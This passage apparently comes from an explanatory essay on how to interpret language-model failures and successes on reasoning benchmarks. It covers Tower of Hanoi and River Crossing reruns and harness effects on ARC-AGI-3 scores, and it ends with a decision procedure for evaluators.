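| Disks | Moves | 99 percent accuracy per move | 99.9 percent accuracy per move |
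|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73 | 97 |
| 7 | 127 | 28 | 88 |
| 8 | 255 | 8 | 77 |
| 10 | 1,023 | less than 0.01 | 36 |

Shojaee and colleagues tested a related explanation, that random sampling of tokens causes the collapse. When DeepSeek-R1 always wrote its most probable token, it still collapsed, slightly earlier than with sampling. But this test removes only the randomness. A model's most probable move can still be wrong, and such errors add up in the same way.

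A constant error rate doesn't fit all the results, though. If a model made an error about every 40 moves, as the eight-disk results suggest, it would solve fewer than half of the five-disk puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all of them. It also made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. So the error rate seems to rise with the size of the puzzle, which p^L doesn't explain.

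### Later reruns

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To rule out answer length as a cause of failure, they asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time and started each request where the last one ended. The model still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling with four or more disks and often moving disks back and forth endlessly. This is good evidence against output length as the main cause, but it doesn't rule out accumulated errors, since one wrong move in any request still spoils the whole solution.

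On River Crossing, they used only solvable puzzles, and the results were very different from Apple's. Gemini solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three. With room for four, two pairs can cross and one pair can row back, so nobody is ever separated from their own agent. Repeating this takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs but no planning. The puzzle with five pairs and room for three has very few valid solutions. Gemini also had little trouble with two or three pairs and a boat for two, the size at which most of Apple's models began to fail, so their failure there wasn't a limit of reasoning models in general.

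The number of moves is a poor measure of a puzzle's difficulty. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) argues that what a model can learn about these puzzles also depends on how many moves are possible at each step and how local their effects are.

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles, three of them Apple's. Accuracy still dropped sharply beyond a certain size, often by more than 50 percent. Utsho and colleagues take a sudden drop as a sign of pattern matching because they expect true reasoning to fail gradually. But their paper gives the p^L formula, which predicts a sharp drop for any solver that makes occasional mistakes. Their checking program also fails any Tower of Hanoi answer whose moves aren't in the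 required three-part form, so it counts a formatting error the same as an illegal move. Shojaee and colleagues had filtered out answers in the wrong form. The result is good evidence that models of 2025 still failed on large puzzles, but it doesn't establish why.

Recent models can solve some planning puzzles that used to be hard. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro succeed on block-stacking problems, using their written reasoning as working memory.

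A better design would separate choosing a move from keeping track of the disks. *LEAD* (2026) does this for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. The prompt contains the best strategy, and the model has to write both its next move and the resulting position. A wrong move means the model has misapplied the strategy, while a right move with a wrong position means it has lost track of the position. In one version, the model sees only the current position and makes a single move, so earlier text can't cause a mistake.

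### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games played on a two-dimensional grid. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so a model has to discover them by trial and error. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people needed. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with a special setup, but ARC Prize measured 70.3 percent in the standard setup.

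ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the two setups in its account of an earlier version of the model. In the standard harness, the model can keep notes during a game, but it has to decide what to write in them. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's reasoning from one request to the next, in a form that outsiders can't read. When a conversation gets too long, the adapter uses compaction, which replaces the older parts with a summary.

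The standard harness is meant to compare models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, while the adapter is meant to measure how well a model does with the memory features its maker designed for it. ARC Prize reports both scores and labels them.

OpenAI had described the problem in July 2026, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 percent. The official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its past moves and some short notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again at every turn. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised its score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent while using one sixth of the output tokens.

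ARC Prize's figures for GPT-6 Astra fit this explanation. They show the score at each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| xhigh | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| high | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| none | 35.2 | 96.7 |

With the adapter, effort hardly mattered. In the standard harness it mattered a great deal, as one would expect if the model has to reconstruct its understanding every time. (The better result with no reasoning than with a little is unexplained.)

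The adapter contains no information about the games and keeps only what the model worked out itself. The people who set the human baseline could also remember their earlier thoughts, so comparing the model with people seems fairer with the adapter. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third setup, where it could write and run code, and Astra built programs for each game, such as a maze solver. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human players had no code interpreter.

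Unlike the adapter, the standard harness tests whether a model can choose what to write down for later. That skill is useful when software doesn't preserve a model's reasoning. GPT-6.2 Astra's lower score means that it plays less efficiently under those conditions, not that it can't work out the games.

Press coverage and advertising each gave half of this. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* credits the high score to the software, while the announcement in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3" and gives only the 99.9 percent. Comparing several models shows that both the model and the setup matter:

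| Model | Standard setup | Reasoning kept, with compaction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3 | 38.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra, max effort | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |

The comparison is rough, because OpenAI ran Sol on the public games, while ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on a different set. Still, going from Sol to GPT-6 Astra raised the score by 49 points in one setup and 60 in the other, while changing the setup raised it by 25 to 36 points. A harness with which Sol scored 38.3 percent can't by itself account for a score of 99.9 percent. The newer models also did better in both setups, which is hard to explain if capability belongs only to a particular combination of model and harness.

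### When success misleads

The opposite error is to mistake success in a helpful format for general ability. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of a model that has memorized a huge table of sums. It would pass a test that used only those sums, but it couldn't add. Similarly, a correct Lua program for the Tower of Hanoi may come from memory, and a perfect score on Wei's multiplication grid doesn't test the model on the part of the work that the grid does for it.

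Even a perfect score on new problems is evidence only about problems of that kind. ARC Prize says its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world, and doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model impressive but says the key question is how robustly it can model new environments. To test this, an evaluator could remove the help one piece at a time and then change the problems in ways the format wasn't designed for.

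But dismissing a success because the model works differently from a person is also a mistake, which Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism. A model can add even if its method is unfamiliar, as long as the method works on sums the model hasn't seen.

### A decision procedure

Before blaming either the model or the format, an evaluator should work through these steps:

1. Check that the problem has a solution, preferably by having a program find one, and that the instructions ask for the same thing as the scoring.
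2. Set aside failed answers that are cut off, unreadable or in the wrong form.
3. Find the first real error in each remaining answer, and note whether the model chose a wrong step or lost track of the situation.
4. Estimate the accuracy per step on short problems, and use p^L to predict the score on long ones. If the real score is about the same, accumulated errors are enough to explain it. If it's much lower, something else goes wrong as the problems grow.
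5. Change the format, the room for written steps, the memory and the tools separately. For each change, write down what work the model no longer has to do.
6. Look up the result in the table.

| Observation | Supported conclusion | Unsupported conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The model fails in one format | It is unreliable in that format | It can't solve the problem |
| It fails in one format and succeeds in another that does none of the work | It has the skill, and the first format hides it | The failure won't affect users |
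| It fails in every format tried | None of these formats brings out the skill | The skill is absent, or no network of this kind could learn it |
| It fails only on longer problems | Its method doesn't extend to that length, or small errors add up | It has learned nothing general |
| It fails only without written steps | It can't do the whole calculation in the forward passes available | It can't solve the problem |
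| Training fails with many random seeds | This network rarely learns from this data in this format | No weights would solve the problem, or every format would fail |
| The model succeeds only in a helpful format | It can do the work that the format leaves to it | It can do the rest of the work, or will succeed in ordinary formats |
| It succeeds only with a tool | The model and the tool can solve the problem together | The model can carry out the steps alone |

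The row on random seeds is about training a model, while the others are about testing one that already exists.

Several rows can apply to the same failure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on the Tower of Hanoi only with many disks, and it succeeded when a computer could make the moves. These results suggest that it knew a method but couldn't carry it out reliably for 255 moves. Apple's broader claim about reasoning and Lawsen's claim that the failures reflect only limits on answer length both go beyond this evidence. Testing whether the model could choose the right move from any position would require giving it one position at a time.
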